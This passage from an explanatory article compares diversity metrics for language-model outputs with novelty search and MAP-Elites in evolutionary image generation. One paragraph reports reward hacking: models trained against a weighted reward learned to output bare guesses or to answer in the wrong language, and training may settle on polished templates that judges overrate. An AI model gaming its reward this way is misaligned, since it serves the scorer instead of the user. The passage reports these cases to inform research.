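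Measures of meaning can also disagree. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, combining the five directions with the instruction gave the largest gain in average distance over all pairs of outputs, but showing the model three earlier outputs gave the largest gain in distance to the nearest neighbour. The results can differ because the average reflects how widely the outputs spread, while the nearest-neighbour distance reveals duplicates. For example, if each direction produced 30 identical ideas, and ideas from different directions had a distance of 1, the average distance over all pairs would be 0.81, although every nearest neighbour would be at a distance of 0.

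Counting ideas directly requires a rule for responses that contain several. Of the 750 responses with time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 offered a choice of metaphors. The effective number of ideas, which weights each idea by how often it occurs, was 6.2 with these responses included and 1.9 among those that gave only one metaphor, usually a river. The higher figure came largely from five models that often offered a choice, so it overstates the variety that a person asking for one metaphor would get.

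### From evolved pictures to language models

Evolving pictures and generating text differ most in their starting points. Almost all possible images are noise, so an image search has to get away from noise. A language model starts with a strong tendency to write what people write, and the formula for p(x) shows how this tendency protects it from producing noise.

Suppose a judge wrongly rates a page of gibberish 0.5 higher than a good story, but the original model is 10^30 times more likely to write the story. With β = 0.01, the trained model is still about 200 million times more likely to write the story. With β = 0.005, the gibberish becomes far more likely than the story. In practice, training may never reach that point, because it can reinforce only responses that the model samples. A polished template is a more likely result, since the original model already writes it often and judges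 rate it highly.

Starting from human data makes a model less likely to produce noise, but it can still learn to produce a degenerate output if the reward strongly favours it. The image generator that He and colleagues trained had also learned from a large dataset of images, yet without a penalty it produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Language models have learned to output bare guesses or to answer in the wrong language when a weighted reward favoured doing so.

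The main lesson about combining metrics still applies to text. Rewarding difference without checking quality produced useless variety in Hu and colleagues' experiments, as novelty alone does in unrestricted image searches, and a gate helped in both settings. The five directions in Ibrahim and colleagues' method also resemble the cells of a MAP-Elites archive, because each direction gets its own share of the outputs and a popular idea can't take over the set. Unlike MAP-Elites, their method doesn't replace a weak output with a better one in the same direction.

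Language-model training usually has no archive. Novelty search penalises the thousandth river metaphor because the archive contains earlier ones, while a bonus for diversity within a group compares it with perhaps seven other responses. If a model chooses among k equally likely ideas, and any two different ideas are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance between two responses is 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.875 for eight and 0.999 for a thousand, so a bonus based on average distance hardly distinguishes a model with eight ideas from one with a thousand. The bonus also doesn't account for what other models write, so a response can earn it in full by differing from the rest of its group even if every other model gives that same answer.
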